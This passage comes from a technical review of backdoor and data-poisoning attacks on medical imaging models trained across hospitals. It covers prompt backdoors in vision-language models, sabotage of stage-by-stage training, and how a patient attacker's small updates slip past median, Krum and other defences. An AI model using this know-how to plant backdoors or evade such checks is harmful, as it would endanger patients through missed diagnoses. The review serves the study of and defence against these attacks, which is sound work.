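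The amount of poisoned data is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 1% of the malicious hospital's images in one place and about 1% of the whole training set in another. With ten hospitals of equal size, the second figure would be 10% of the malicious hospital's images.

One of the non-medical tests resembles incremental learning. The malicious participant left after the first ten rounds, and ten rounds later the attack success rate had dropped by only about 5% on average. Arazzi and colleagues attribute the small drop to the frozen reader, since later training cannot change the features the trigger relies on. However, the honest participants kept training on the same data, so the later rounds were not a new stage of incremental learning.

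### Prompts in a federation, and prompts that travel

In *Compromising Federated Medical AI*, Khan, Chandio and colleagues (2025) attacked medical vision-language models in which participants train and share only a prompt, which the software places before each disease name. They compared pooled training with a simulated federation of fewer than ten participants.

| Data | Pooled: success (clean accuracy) | Federated: success (clean accuracy) |
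|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, RSNA18 | 100% (49.5%) | 61.1% (62.8%) |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-X | 99.9% (81.8%) | 50.0% (81.8%) |
| Bowel tissue | 97.4% (89.5%) | 27.7% (90.8%) |

The attack on pooled data poisoned 5% of the data. The attack on the federation was weaker, even when the researchers raised the poisoned share to 50%. This fits the idea that averaging dilutes a dishonest hospital's contribution. The result is also the most direct comparison of pooled and federated training on medical images.

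The federated attack may be even weaker than the table suggests. The researchers made each category the target in turn and averaged the results. If COVID-X has two categories and the test images include both, a model unaffected by the trigger would average exactly 50%, because it assigns every image to one category or the other. The COVID-X result could therefore mean that the backdoor had no effect. RSNA18 has three categories, so such a model would average 33% there, and the 61% result is evidence of a real backdoor.

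Prompts are small enough to publish and download, which creates a risk from suppliers. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the prompts of one medical model, then moved the prompts and triggers unchanged to another. In tests with four models and six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images, some of the backdoors kept working, depending on the dataset and the source model. The experiment did not involve a group of hospitals, but it suggests that a consortium that replaces its base model while keeping its old prompts should not assume that a backdoor has gone.

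### Models that produce images

Some methods that reduce forgetting do so by replaying artificial examples, so a poisoned image generator could harm a diagnostic model at every later stage. Jin and Li (2023), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, attacked a generator that four simulated hospitals trained together. They split 3,297 skin images evenly and at random among the hospitals in one experiment, and did the same with 5,856 chest X-rays in another. One hospital pasted a small square onto each of its images.

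The generator began to produce distorted images for everyone. On skin images, a 32-pixel square increased a standard measure of visual difference from real images by 54% for benign lesions. Jin and Li call this a backdoor, but it resembles sabotage, because the damage appears without a trigger and anyone who looked at the output would notice it. A diagnostic model trained on these images was less useful. Jin and Li did not test a generator that makes realistic scans and adds a faint trigger to some of them, which would be more dangerous.

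In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to an extra CT. The study included 102 patients from five real centres. Four centres trained the model and the fifth only tested it.

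Raggio and colleagues poisoned one centre's scans by blending in random noise at strengths of 10%, 50% and 100%. At high strength, plainly averaging the centres' updates produced a useless model. Taking the median instead brought performance back close to normal in most cases. At low strength the median helped less consistently, and they suggest that a little noise may look just like the ordinary differences between centres.

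This is the only attack experiment described here in which the participants are real centres, with different scanners and settings, though it is not a backdoor attack either and the centres did not join in stages. Randomly dividing one dataset could not have produced a result like the one about faint noise.

### Pen marks, rulers and scanner artefacts

A model can also acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. A doctor may circle a suspicious mole in pen or lay a ruler next to it before photographing it, and a faulty detector can leave a streak across every scan. Jin and Li point out that many medical images naturally contain patches that resemble triggers, and give examples from endoscopy and skin photography. If such a mark accompanies one diagnosis often enough, the model can learn to base that diagnosis on the mark instead of on signs of the disease.

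A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 photographs of moles, 200 of which are melanomas. Its doctors drew in ink on 100 of the moles, and 80 of those were melanomas, compared with 120 (13%) of the other 900. A model that rates inked moles as more likely to be melanomas is using a real pattern in this clinic's data. At a second clinic, where a nurse marks every mole before removal, the same model gives false alarms. At a third, where nobody draws on patients, it may miss melanomas because the ink it relies on is absent.

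The labels in this example are all correct, and melanoma is only more likely when the mark is present. A planted trigger is usually paired with the attacker's chosen answer in almost every image, because the attacker adds it for that purpose. Another hospital is also likely to supply images of harmless moles with ink on them, which can weaken the accidental association, just as honest data can weaken a trigger based on a demographic group.

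Accidental triggers are easier to find in one respect, because they appear in ordinary images and a hospital can compare the model's answers with and without the mark. But the usual accuracy test can hide them, because relying on ink raises the model's score at the first clinic. The error appears only on images from elsewhere, which is a good reason for a consortium to test each new version at every hospital.

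Scanner artefacts are the hardest of these to deal with because they often appear throughout one hospital's images. If the hospital with the oldest scanner also treats the sickest patients, the model may learn to treat streaks from that scanner as a sign of disease. A reviewer may not recognise a streak as a mark.

A malicious person can also exploit an accidental trigger. Someone who discovers that ink changes the diagnosis can use a pen to change it, without tampering with the training data. An investigator who checked that data for tampering would find none.

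### How far the results carry over to hospitals

Most of the participants in these experiments existed only in software.

| Experiment | Participants | How the data were divided | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | None (pooled) | Not divided | 10–30% |
| Yang and colleagues | None (one imaging centre) | Not divided | Not given |
| Fime and colleagues | 5 simulated | One main category each | Not given |
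| Arazzi and colleagues | 10 simulated | At random | About 1% |
| Khan, Chandio and colleagues | Fewer than 10, simulated | Not given | 5% pooled, up to 50% federated |
| Jin and Li | 4 simulated | At random | All of one participant's images |
| Raggio and colleagues | 4 real centres, and 1 for testing | By centre | One centre's scans, with 10–100% noise |

When researchers split one dataset at random, every simulated hospital has the same mix of patients and the same scanners. Real differences between hospitals might hide a malicious update among unusual but honest ones, or they might weaken the trigger, which would have to work on images from scanners the attacker has never seen. Arazzi and colleagues found some support for the first possibility on everyday photographs. As they made the distribution of categories more uneven, the attack success rate rose from 81% to 89%, partly because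 fewer honest participants had images of the target category. They divided the medical images evenly, so they did not test this effect on medical data.

Even public data can be divided more realistically. *FedGT* (2023) sorted 19,759 skin images into six groups by the imaging system that produced them, then repeatedly halved the largest group until there were 15. The simulated hospitals then differed so much in size and mix of diagnoses that the choice of which ones were malicious significantly affected the outcome. The result of an experiment with a single malicious hospital, chosen once, may therefore depend more on that hospital than on the attack.

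Image size is another limitation. The standard version of MedMNIST shrinks every image to 28 by 28 pixels, so a trigger that covers a tenth of the image covers about 78 pixels. In a full-size X-ray with millions of pixels, an attacker has much more room to hide a pattern, but the hospital's software may shrink or compress the image and destroy the pattern. Experiments with tiny images can't show which effect matters more. The skin, kidney and CT experiments used larger images and are better evidence that a diagnostic model can learn a faint trigger, but they are limited because one party controlled all the data.

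Some published numbers are unusable. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* tested several kinds of poisoning, including backdoors, with 20% of participants malicious. It reports that accuracy fell from about 95% to between 75% and 85%. But it also states that its attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" between 30% and 70%, so those rates are not measurements.

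The experiments show that diagnostic models can learn backdoors when an attacker poisons a substantial share of pooled data. They also give reasonable grounds to think that one participant in ten can plant a backdoor in some federations. They do not reliably show how often an attack would succeed among real hospitals.

### The experiment that is missing

A search up to early December 2026 found no experiment that combines a backdoor, incremental learning and real data from several hospitals. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements. *Review learning* trained a model in stages across three real hospitals but did not test an attack. The synthetic CT study used real centres but had no incremental stages or backdoor. *A federated incremental blockchain framework with privacy preserving XAI optimization* compares defences on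 heart-disease and breast-cancer data against added noise, flipped labels and two attacks that optimise the malicious updates, but none of these is a backdoor.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They could take stored scans from, say, five hospitals and train a model at each in turn, with and without a remedy for forgetting. They would poison one hospital's stage. After every later stage, they would measure clean accuracy and attack success separately for each hospital's patients, because an average could hide a backdoor that works on only one scanner. They would also need to test the triggered scans on a model trained in the same way without poison. Otherwise they could mistake a trigger that fools even an unpoisoned model, or a collapsed model, for a backdoor.

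Experiments should vary the order of the hospitals, which one is dishonest, and how many images are altered, down to the few dozen that one technician could alter. An attack that fails when fewer than 10% of images are altered would be much less worrying for a large pool than one that works with 25 images.

Even a complete set of success rates would not reveal how many patients come to harm. A rough estimate of the additional missed diagnoses is

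*T* × (*s* − *m*) × *u*

where *T* is the number of sick patients whose scans carry the trigger, *s* is the attack success rate, *m* is the share of such patients the model misses anyway, and *u* is the share of the model's mistakes that clinicians fail to correct. Suppose an attacker gets the trigger into the scans of 200 patients with pneumonia. If the attack succeeds on 95% of them, the model normally misses 7%, and clinicians catch three quarters of its mistakes, about 44 more patients go home without a diagnosis.

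For comparison, suppose poisoning also lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point and the hospitals use the model on 100,000 scans a year. The model would make 1,000 more errors a year, and clinicians would miss 250 of them. This loss of accuracy, which most papers describe as negligible, could harm more people than the backdoor itself, although many of the errors would be minor.

The severity of each mistake also matters. In Abtahi's hypothetical attack on a federated pathology model, the fault affects rare cancers. If one slide in 1,000 shows such a cancer, missing every case lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The experiment should therefore count errors by diagnosis and by their likely consequences for the patient. For synthetic CT, researchers could calculate a treatment plan from the poisoned image and check how much radiation would reach the tumour and the healthy brain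 around it.

*u* is the hardest quantity to obtain because it depends on how clinicians respond to the model. They may overrule it when it labels a scan with obvious pneumonia as clear, but accept the same label when the pneumonia is faint. A team could measure this without putting patients at risk by giving radiologists old scans with known outcomes, showing them the poisoned model's advice without revealing which scans carry a trigger, and counting how often they follow it.

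## Can a poisoned contribution be told apart from an unusual hospital?

Strange data in one hospital's training stage may come from an attack, or only from an old scanner and an unusual mix of patients. Existing checks catch most stages that damage a model, at least when the honest stages resemble one another. Backdoors are harder to catch because they do no visible damage. The experiments behind the three checks examined here used everyday photographs, so they did not test the checks against real differences between hospitals.

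### Honest hospitals leave fingerprints

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to tell which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. It was right almost every time, even though they used only images taken from the same angle. Some of its clues may have nothing to do with the hospitals, since publishers shrink images and adjust their contrast before releasing them. Other clues do come from the hospitals, since one collection consists of intensive-care patients, many with visible breathing tubes and chest drains.

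Scanners leave detectable traces in images, even within a single collection. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier picked the correct scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of chest X-rays, and the correct institution out of 37 for 46.6%. Random guessing would be right about 7% and 3% of the time. For brain MRI, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that patients' measured attributes do not explain why a model's features reveal where a scan was made. Matching patients on those attributes would therefore not make two hospitals' scans look alike.

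Tissue images show how strong the effect can be. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 image patches from five centres and five cancer types and ran them through ten pathology models. For each patch they looked at the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

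An index below 1 means the centre affects a model's features more than the disease does. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the other scored only 1.2. A classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. A later comparison of 20 models, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises, also found none that was fully robust to differences between centres.

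Developers can weaken these fingerprints. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that made every pathology model in the test less sensitive to which centre an image came from, and only slightly changed how well the models separated the diagnoses. A detector built on such a model might raise fewer false alarms about honest hospitals. But if the training makes the model ignore differences in colour and contrast, the detector could also miss a trigger made of them.

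### Every detector makes an assumption

Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as poisoned. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some pictures of cats in a large photograph collection and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to another picture then made the trained model more likely to label it "cat". The altered pictures were plausible because real photographs can also show cats in hats.

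Some features act as triggers without any attacker, as ink on a mole does. In the same collection, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a model output "tennis ball". Rafferty and Rajan give another medical example, in which models treat pacemakers on X-rays as a sign of chronic heart disease.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions each one relies on. They did not study hospital data, and the last column of the table is this report's inference about it.

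| Assumption | Attack that escapes | Honest data that could cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents poisoned images differently from clean ones | One designed to blend in with clean images | Images from a second scanner |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | A realistic object, such as a hat | A printed marker in the corner of a scan |
| Poisoned images do not help the model with clean ones | Some clean-label attacks | A rare disease unlike the others |
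| Every important clean feature appears in more images than the attacker can alter | One that alters more images than the defence allows for | A diagnosis with only a few examples |

They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more example of it to the training data greatly changes the model's answers on other images that have it. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They also developed an approximation that needs less computation, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks.

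If a scanner's mark is the strongest feature in a consortium's data, this method would flag that scanner's images. Khaddaj and colleagues would not necessarily count that as a mistake, because anyone who can reproduce the mark can use it as a trigger. But removing those images could also remove an honest hospital's patients from the data.

### How one blurred stage damages the others

Detection is easier when the attack makes the model worse. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls the data of one stage, never sees the model, and knows nothing about the other stages. The attacker degrades the images, for example by blurring them, but leaves the labels correct and adds no trigger, so the attack is sabotage rather than a backdoor.

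In one version the attacker blurs every image in the stage. In the other, the bait attack, the attacker blurs the images in only half of the categories. The model can then tell the categories apart by sharpness and learns less about what the objects look like.

The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five stages with two categories each and used the bait attack on the third. The table shows final accuracy without and with the attack. The first row is for a model that trained on all the data together, and the other rows are for models that learned one stage at a time.

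| Training | Earlier categories | Poisoned stage | Later categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 93.6% → 46.2% | 92.4% → 92.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 62.3% → 43.8% | 50.2% → 41.9% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 11.6% → 3.7% | 20.0% → 16.7% | 24.0% → 24.9% |

When the model trained on all the data together, the damage stayed within the two poisoned categories, because sharp images of the other eight were present throughout and preserved the model's ability to recognize them. In incremental learning, the third stage has no such images to correct the model, so the weight changes disrupt what it learned before and leave a worse starting point for later learning.

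The harm to accuracy on later categories is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on later categories did not fall, but this is weak evidence either way because the model's overall accuracy was only 18% even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, with the learning without forgetting method, blurring both categories did little harm to accuracy on earlier categories. On CIFAR-100, with a related method, it cut accuracy on earlier categories from 31.1% to 18.1% and barely affected later ones.

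When the researchers made the remedy for forgetting ten times stronger, the damage to later skills fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the damage to earlier skills rose from 3.1 to 7.1. This may be because the model retained more of its earlier skills and so had more to lose.

Replay was much more effective. With a memory of 2,000 images, accuracy on earlier categories was 73.8% under the bait attack, compared with 73.9% without an attack, and accuracy on later categories did not drop either. The attacker poisoned only one stage, so every earlier image in the memory was guaranteed to be clean. Pawlak and colleagues warn that the result relies on this unrealistic guarantee.

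The attack also requires altering many images. Blurring 80% of the images in the chosen categories did much less damage than blurring all of them. In a stage of 2,000 scans with equally common diagnoses, the attacker would have to alter about 1,000. A technician who can tamper with 100 scans couldn't do this, but it would be easy for a hospital that controls its own stage or an intruder who can change a scanner's settings.

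A blurry scanner could have the same effect by accident if a hospital used it mainly for its sickest patients. *LargeMonitor* (2026) describes software meant to identify whether a change in incoming data comes from new categories, a new kind of image, or corruption such as noise or blur. Even if the software correctly identified blur, it would not show whether someone had caused it deliberately.

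For this kind of attack, intent may not matter much, because a consortium would want to reject a stage that ruins the model whether the cause is malice or a faulty scanner.

### Comparing the model before and after a stage

Pawlak and colleagues found that the most obvious check, testing the new model on images the hospital held back from training, can fail because those images come from the same poisoned batch. A model that has learned to rely on blur does reasonably well on blurred images and much worse on clean ones. In sequential training, the next hospital could notice the drop by testing the model on images from its own patients.

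Their detector looks inside the model. It works as follows:

1. The software saves the model before the stage and keeps a second copy after it.
2. It runs the same images through both versions and averages the activity in each layer of the network.
3. It measures the distance between the two averages at each layer and adds up these distances from the first layer to the last.
4. If the running total climbs more steeply than a threshold, the software treats the stage as poisoned and restores the saved model. (This is a rollback.)

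To set the threshold, the defender picks an early stage it trusts, trains on it several times from different random starting points, and records how steep the climb is each time. A threshold at the 90th percentile of these values gave the best balance. It caught 85% of the stages in which every category was blurred. In the bait test, it caught 70% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean stages. A threshold at the 75th percentile caught 80% of the bait attacks but wrongly flagged 20% of the clean stages.

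All the clean stages came from CIFAR-100. They showed different objects, but the images had the same size and origin, so they differed much less than images from two scanners would. A threshold based on the first hospital's data could therefore flag the second hospital simply because it is a different hospital. The tests also included no backdoors, and it is unclear whether a backdoor would change the layers enough to exceed the threshold.

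### When a guarantee is impossible

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) asked when a defender can guarantee that a model will learn despite poisoning, with a proof that its error falls towards zero as the number of stages grows. They studied methods that penalise changes to the weights, such as elastic weight consolidation.

One classification sorts attacks by frequency, size and average direction. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed share of all stages, however many there are, and infrequent if it poisons at most a fixed number. It is bounded if the size of each change grows more slowly than the number of stages. It is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average to zero. The combinations fall into four regimes.

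| Frequency | Size | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Guarantee, if the defender checks pairs of updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Guarantee, if the defender adjusts the penalties |

The proof for frequent, shifted attacks uses a model with a single weight. For example, this weight could be the diameter, in millimetres, above which a lesion needs a biopsy. The right value is 10, and the model starts at 6. At each stage, the model moves part of the way towards the value that the new hospital's data suggest. The attacker makes every hospital's data suggest 12.

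If the model moves halfway each time, it goes to 9, then 10.5, then 11.25, and ends up at 12. A stronger penalty would slow this down. If the model moves only 1% of the way, it is still below 7 after ten poisoned stages, but with honest data it would have reached only about 6.4. In general, the error after *T* stages is

Δ + (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*_T)(*e*₀ − Δ)

Δ is the attacker's shift, *e*₀ is the model's initial error, and each *c* is the share of the old value the model keeps at that stage. Whatever penalties are chosen, the error becomes Δ if the product of the *c*'s shrinks to zero, and part of the initial error remains forever if it does not.

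The attacker in the proof poisons every stage in the same way, and no method could recover the truth from data that never contain it. The proof does not show that frequent attacks always succeed, or that an attacker who controls a tenth of the stages would. Hu and Duan's explanation that a persistent shift can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change in the data is more useful to a group of hospitals than the proof.

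The distinction between frequent and infrequent attacks is also hard to apply to a short chain of hospitals. When one of ten hospitals is dishonest, the attack is infrequent if that hospital trains the model only once, and frequent if the group keeps sending the model around.

### Comparing two updates in a row

A large change in the weights may come from a malicious stage that corrupts a good model or from an honest stage that repairs a corrupted one. Hu and Duan tell these cases apart by combining two consecutive updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out.

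The biopsy example shows how this works. Suppose the model is at 6 because of an earlier attack and moves halfway at each stage. Two honest hospitals both suggest 10, so it goes to 8 and then 9. The updates are 2 and 1. Subtracting half of the first from the second gives

1 − ½ × 2 = 0

The score is zero although the model moved a long way, because the two hospitals agree. Now suppose that the second hospital's data suggest 20. The model goes from 8 to 14, an update of 6, and the score is

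6 − ½ × 2 = 5

This is half the difference between 20 and 10, and the starting point of 6 doesn't affect it. In a real network, the software does this with matrices, which it calculates from how sharply each stage's errors change with the weights.

The score reveals a disagreement between two stages but not which of them is wrong. If the first hospital had suggested 20 and the second 10, the size of the score would also have been 5. The algorithm therefore discards both stages and returns to the model from before the first. In a chain of ten hospitals, a single alarm would remove a fifth of the contributions, at least one of which may be honest. (The paper's appendix describes a return to the model from before the current stage, so the experiments may have discarded only one.)

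An honest hospital whose patients need a threshold of 20 would also produce a score of 5. The guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the same relationship between images and diagnoses holds at every stage. It also assumes a linear model and an attacker who changes only the labels. Under these assumptions, the limit on the final error grows with the square of the number of poisoned stages and shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of stages. With 100 stages, the part of the limit due to poisoning is about 100 times larger after ten attacks than after one.

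### Ten poisoned stages in a hundred

Hu and Duan also tested the check on neural networks. They randomly divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 into 100 stages and poisoned ten of the stages. A frozen network turned each image into 768 numbers, and they trained only a final layer on those numbers. The software raised an alarm when a score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five.

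Accuracy stayed stable after each attack, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. The detection score jumped each time, and the check caught all ten attacks. With the suspect stages removed, the model was about as accurate as one that had not been attacked. Without the check, it learned more slowly. The check also caught every attack on a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where the attacks disturbed accuracy more.

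This was an easy test in two respects. Random division made all the honest stages statistically alike, which no group of hospitals would be. On CIFAR-100, the attacker also added 10 to all 768 numbers for each image in the stage, a crude change that real tampering with images might not produce. The experiment shows that an attack can be detectable in the weights even when it isn't in the accuracy, but not that the check can distinguish an attack from a new scanner.

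The theory covers attacks that make a model worse in general, but a backdoor is designed not to do that. The check may also miss backdoors because, before calculating the score, it keeps only the directions in which both stages' data vary. A trigger that appears in only one hospital's images would add a direction that the two do not share, so the calculation might remove the evidence that a defender needs. This is an inference from the formula, and Hu and Duan did not test it.

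When attacks are frequent and average out to zero, rejecting suspect stages would leave almost nothing to train on. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalties so that the model changes less in the directions the attacker can exploit most. This worked better than ordinary elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100, and also better than replay. Replay had coped better than elastic weight consolidation when only ten stages were poisoned. It seems to help most when the stored images are mostly clean.

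### Looking for a tight cluster of images

Lin and colleagues' purification method targets backdoors by inspecting the images themselves. A frozen network converts each image in the stage into a list of numbers. Within each category, the software then divides the images into two clusters, keeping each image as close as possible to the centre of its cluster. It compares how spread out the clusters are and marks the tighter one as suspect, because a shared trigger makes images resemble each other.

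The software can readmit some of the suspect images. It first trains the new module on the remaining images for five passes. The model then predicts a label for each suspect image, and the software readmits the image if its effect on the weights closely matches that of a typical image with that label.

In nine tests (three attacks on each of three sets of photographs), the full method kept the attack success rate at or below 1.2%, with clean accuracy between 91% and 99%. Each result comes from a single run, so we cannot tell how much luck was involved. The researchers repeated only one combination, the CIFAR-100 test described earlier, using three random starting points. The attack success rate in that test averaged 0.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, which is reassuring for that combination.

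It is harder to judge how much discarding suspect images reduces accuracy. With the clustering step alone, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 55.7%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the loss of harmless images. It reached 90.7% once the software relabeled and restored some of the suspect images. However, in the experiment with three runs, a version that restored none had a clean accuracy of 91.4%. The two experiments differ in other ways, including how the model chooses a module for each image, so the lost images may not be the main cause of the low accuracy.

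Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a stealthier trigger could make poisoned images blend in with clean ones, and that they did not test attackers who adapt to the filter.

### Would one scanner look the same?

The filter could also mistake honest images for poisoned ones. Suppose 800 of a hospital's 1,000 pneumonia X-rays come from several machines and show varied patients, while the other 200 come from one portable scanner in intensive care, where everyone lies in the same position with similar tubes. Those 200 could easily form the tighter cluster. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have run the filter on hospital data. The finding by de Jong and colleagues that tissue images group by centre makes it plausible. The chest X-ray result is weaker support, since a classifier can recognise a scanner even if its images do not form a tight group.

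The filter almost always splits a category in two and flags one part as suspect, even if nobody has poisoned anything. The exceptions are categories with fewer than ten images and those that split fairly evenly, with more than 35% of the images in the smaller cluster. But the second exception does not apply to a category with more than 1.5 times the median number of images. In a screening programme, healthy scans would usually exceed that limit.

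The filter can also flag the larger cluster as suspect. If 800 scans from a modern machine look very uniform and 200 from older machines vary a lot, it would flag the 800.

Readmitting suspect examples could correct many of these mistakes, because a model that has learned what pneumonia looks like should recognise it in images from a portable scanner too. A rare subtype of a disease is harder to recover, because if all its examples are put in the suspect cluster, the model trains without them and may confidently mislabel them. The software could then discard them or, worse, accept them with the wrong label. As with the rare cancers in Abtahi's scenario, clean accuracy would barely change, so the consortium could lose the ability to diagnose the subtype and not notice.

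### Who can run the checks?

All three methods use information from the stage under suspicion. Lin and colleagues' filter needs the stage's images, and Pawlak and colleagues' detector runs them through both versions of the model. Hu and Duan's score uses the weights, which the next hospital receives anyway, but it also needs measurements that the software calculates from the stage's data.

The host has all of this in pooled training, but only the suspect hospital has it in sequential training, so a dishonest hospital could skip the filter, run the detector on clean images, or report false measurements. The next hospital could compare the two versions of the model on its own patients, but Pawlak and colleagues did not test this. Those patients' images would also lack the trigger, so the comparison would probably miss a backdoor.

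### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned stages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The share of alarms that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of stages that are poisoned, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For every 100 stages, this gives the following averages.

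| Poisoned stages | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |

The two rows use the same detector and differ only in the number of attacks. With one poisoned stage in 100, a hospital that triggers the alarm is still 92% likely to be honest. Since no one has confirmed a poisoning attack on a model in clinical use, the real poisoning rate could well be lower.

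Published tests can make a detector look better than this because they contain many attacks. Pawlak and colleagues write that 8% of the stages in their test were poisoned, but the percentages they report fit 20 poisoned stages and 45 clean ones, which would make 31% poisoned. With those counts, the detector would have raised 14 correct alarms about bait attacks and one false alarm at the 90th-percentile threshold, so 93% of its alarms would have been correct. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, 73% of alarms would be correct if 8% of stages were poisoned, and 24% if 1% were.

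False alarms also accumulate. If the false-alarm rate is 10% and alarms are independent, a chain of ten honest hospitals has a 65% chance of at least one. If the check discards two stages after each alarm, the group would often lose good data when there was no attack.

The false alarms would probably not be independent. A false-alarm rate of 10% could mean that each of ten hospitals triggers the alarm in one stage out of ten, or that one hospital with an unusual scanner triggers it in every stage while the others never do. In the second case, the model never learns from that hospital's patients, whose scans it is most likely to misread.

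The same problem limits the value of a second check. If two checks with these error rates had independent errors, and the consortium acted only when both raised an alarm, the share of true alarms would rise from 8% to 45% with one poisoned stage in 100. But an unusual scanner could easily set off two checks that both look for unusual data. Comparing the training images with the scanner's original files would provide more independent evidence, because an honest hospital's files should match however strange they look. This would expose a technician who altered the training copies, but not an attacker who tampered with the scanner itself.

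## Do defences in federated learning hold through years of updates?

In federated learning, the server receives an update from every hospital in every round, so it can compare them and limit the influence of any that stand out. This often stops a single crude attack. It is much less effective against a hospital that sends slightly poisoned updates for hundreds of rounds, and researchers have rarely tested longer attacks.

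### The median and the patient attacker

Robust aggregation combines the hospitals' updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose five hospitals propose to change one weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, and the last hospital is dishonest. The mean is 2.84, more than twice what any honest hospital proposed. The median, or middle value, is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the dishonest hospital had sent a million. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, also gives 1.1.

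The attacker can do better by sending small updates over many rounds. Suppose another weight matters only when the trigger is present, so honest training hardly affects it and the four honest updates are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. If the attacker sends 0.1, the median is 0.1, and the update does not stand out because an honest hospital sent the same number. After 100 such rounds the weight has moved by 10, whereas a single update of 10 under plain averaging would have moved it by only 2. Real updates vary from round to round, but the honest ones tend to cancel out over time, leaving the attacker's to accumulate.

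Taking the median separately for each weight also lets small shifts add up. A shift of 0.001 is hard to notice in any one weight, but the same shift across a million weights moves the model a distance of √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls the guarantees of such rules weak for this kind of reason. Rules that examine all directions at once have stronger theoretical guarantees, but they often require too much computation to achieve them in practice.

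The median also ignores honest outliers. If the fifth hospital treated children and its patients needed a change of 10, the model would learn almost nothing from it. *ByzFL* (2025) describes a partial remedy: the server makes the updates more alike before it applies the robust rule. The server is then less likely to discard an honest hospital's update, but the model may also learn less about what sets that hospital's patients apart.

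### How many dishonest hospitals can a defence allow for?

Clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit *C* to that length, and the server often adds random noise to obscure what remains. Clipping can be used without assuming a particular number of attackers, but the possible damage grows with their number. If *m* of *n* equally weighted hospitals are dishonest, they can move the model by up to *mC*/*n* in each round. One dishonest hospital can move it by up to 0.01*C* in a group of 100, or 0.2*C* in a group of five.

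Outlier filters reject updates that lie far from the others. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several of the closest. FLAME groups the updates by direction, discards the minority, then clips the rest and adds noise. These filters rely on honest hospitals being in the majority and sending fairly similar updates. Krum's formal condition is slightly stricter than a majority, requiring 2*m* + 2 < *n* when *m* of the *n* hospitals are malicious.

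In a voting defence, the hospitals train several separate models and use the most common answer. This works as long as the attackers corrupt too few models to change the result.

| Hospitals | Share of one hospital | Most attackers for a median | Most attackers for Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 5% | 9 | 8 |

These limits concern extreme updates, so a model with fewer attackers may still be vulnerable to a backdoor. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against 13 defences in a system with 20 participants, about the size of a large hospital consortium. They broke all 13 with at most four dishonest participants, and some with only one. Their attacker knew the server's rule and saw every honest update before sending its own, which is more than a real hospital would normally know. But the underlying problem exists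 even without that knowledge, because any filter that lets the model learn must accept updates close enough to the honest ones, and an attacker can add a backdoor in small steps that stay within that range.

Small changes are also the easiest to undo. Fenaux and colleagues therefore paired a filter with a repair step, in which the server briefly retrains the combined model on trusted images. This step resembles the sharp rise in learning rate that removed backdoors in Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, but it limits each adjustment because the original version often destroyed the model. Three of these pairings withstood every attack in the tests.

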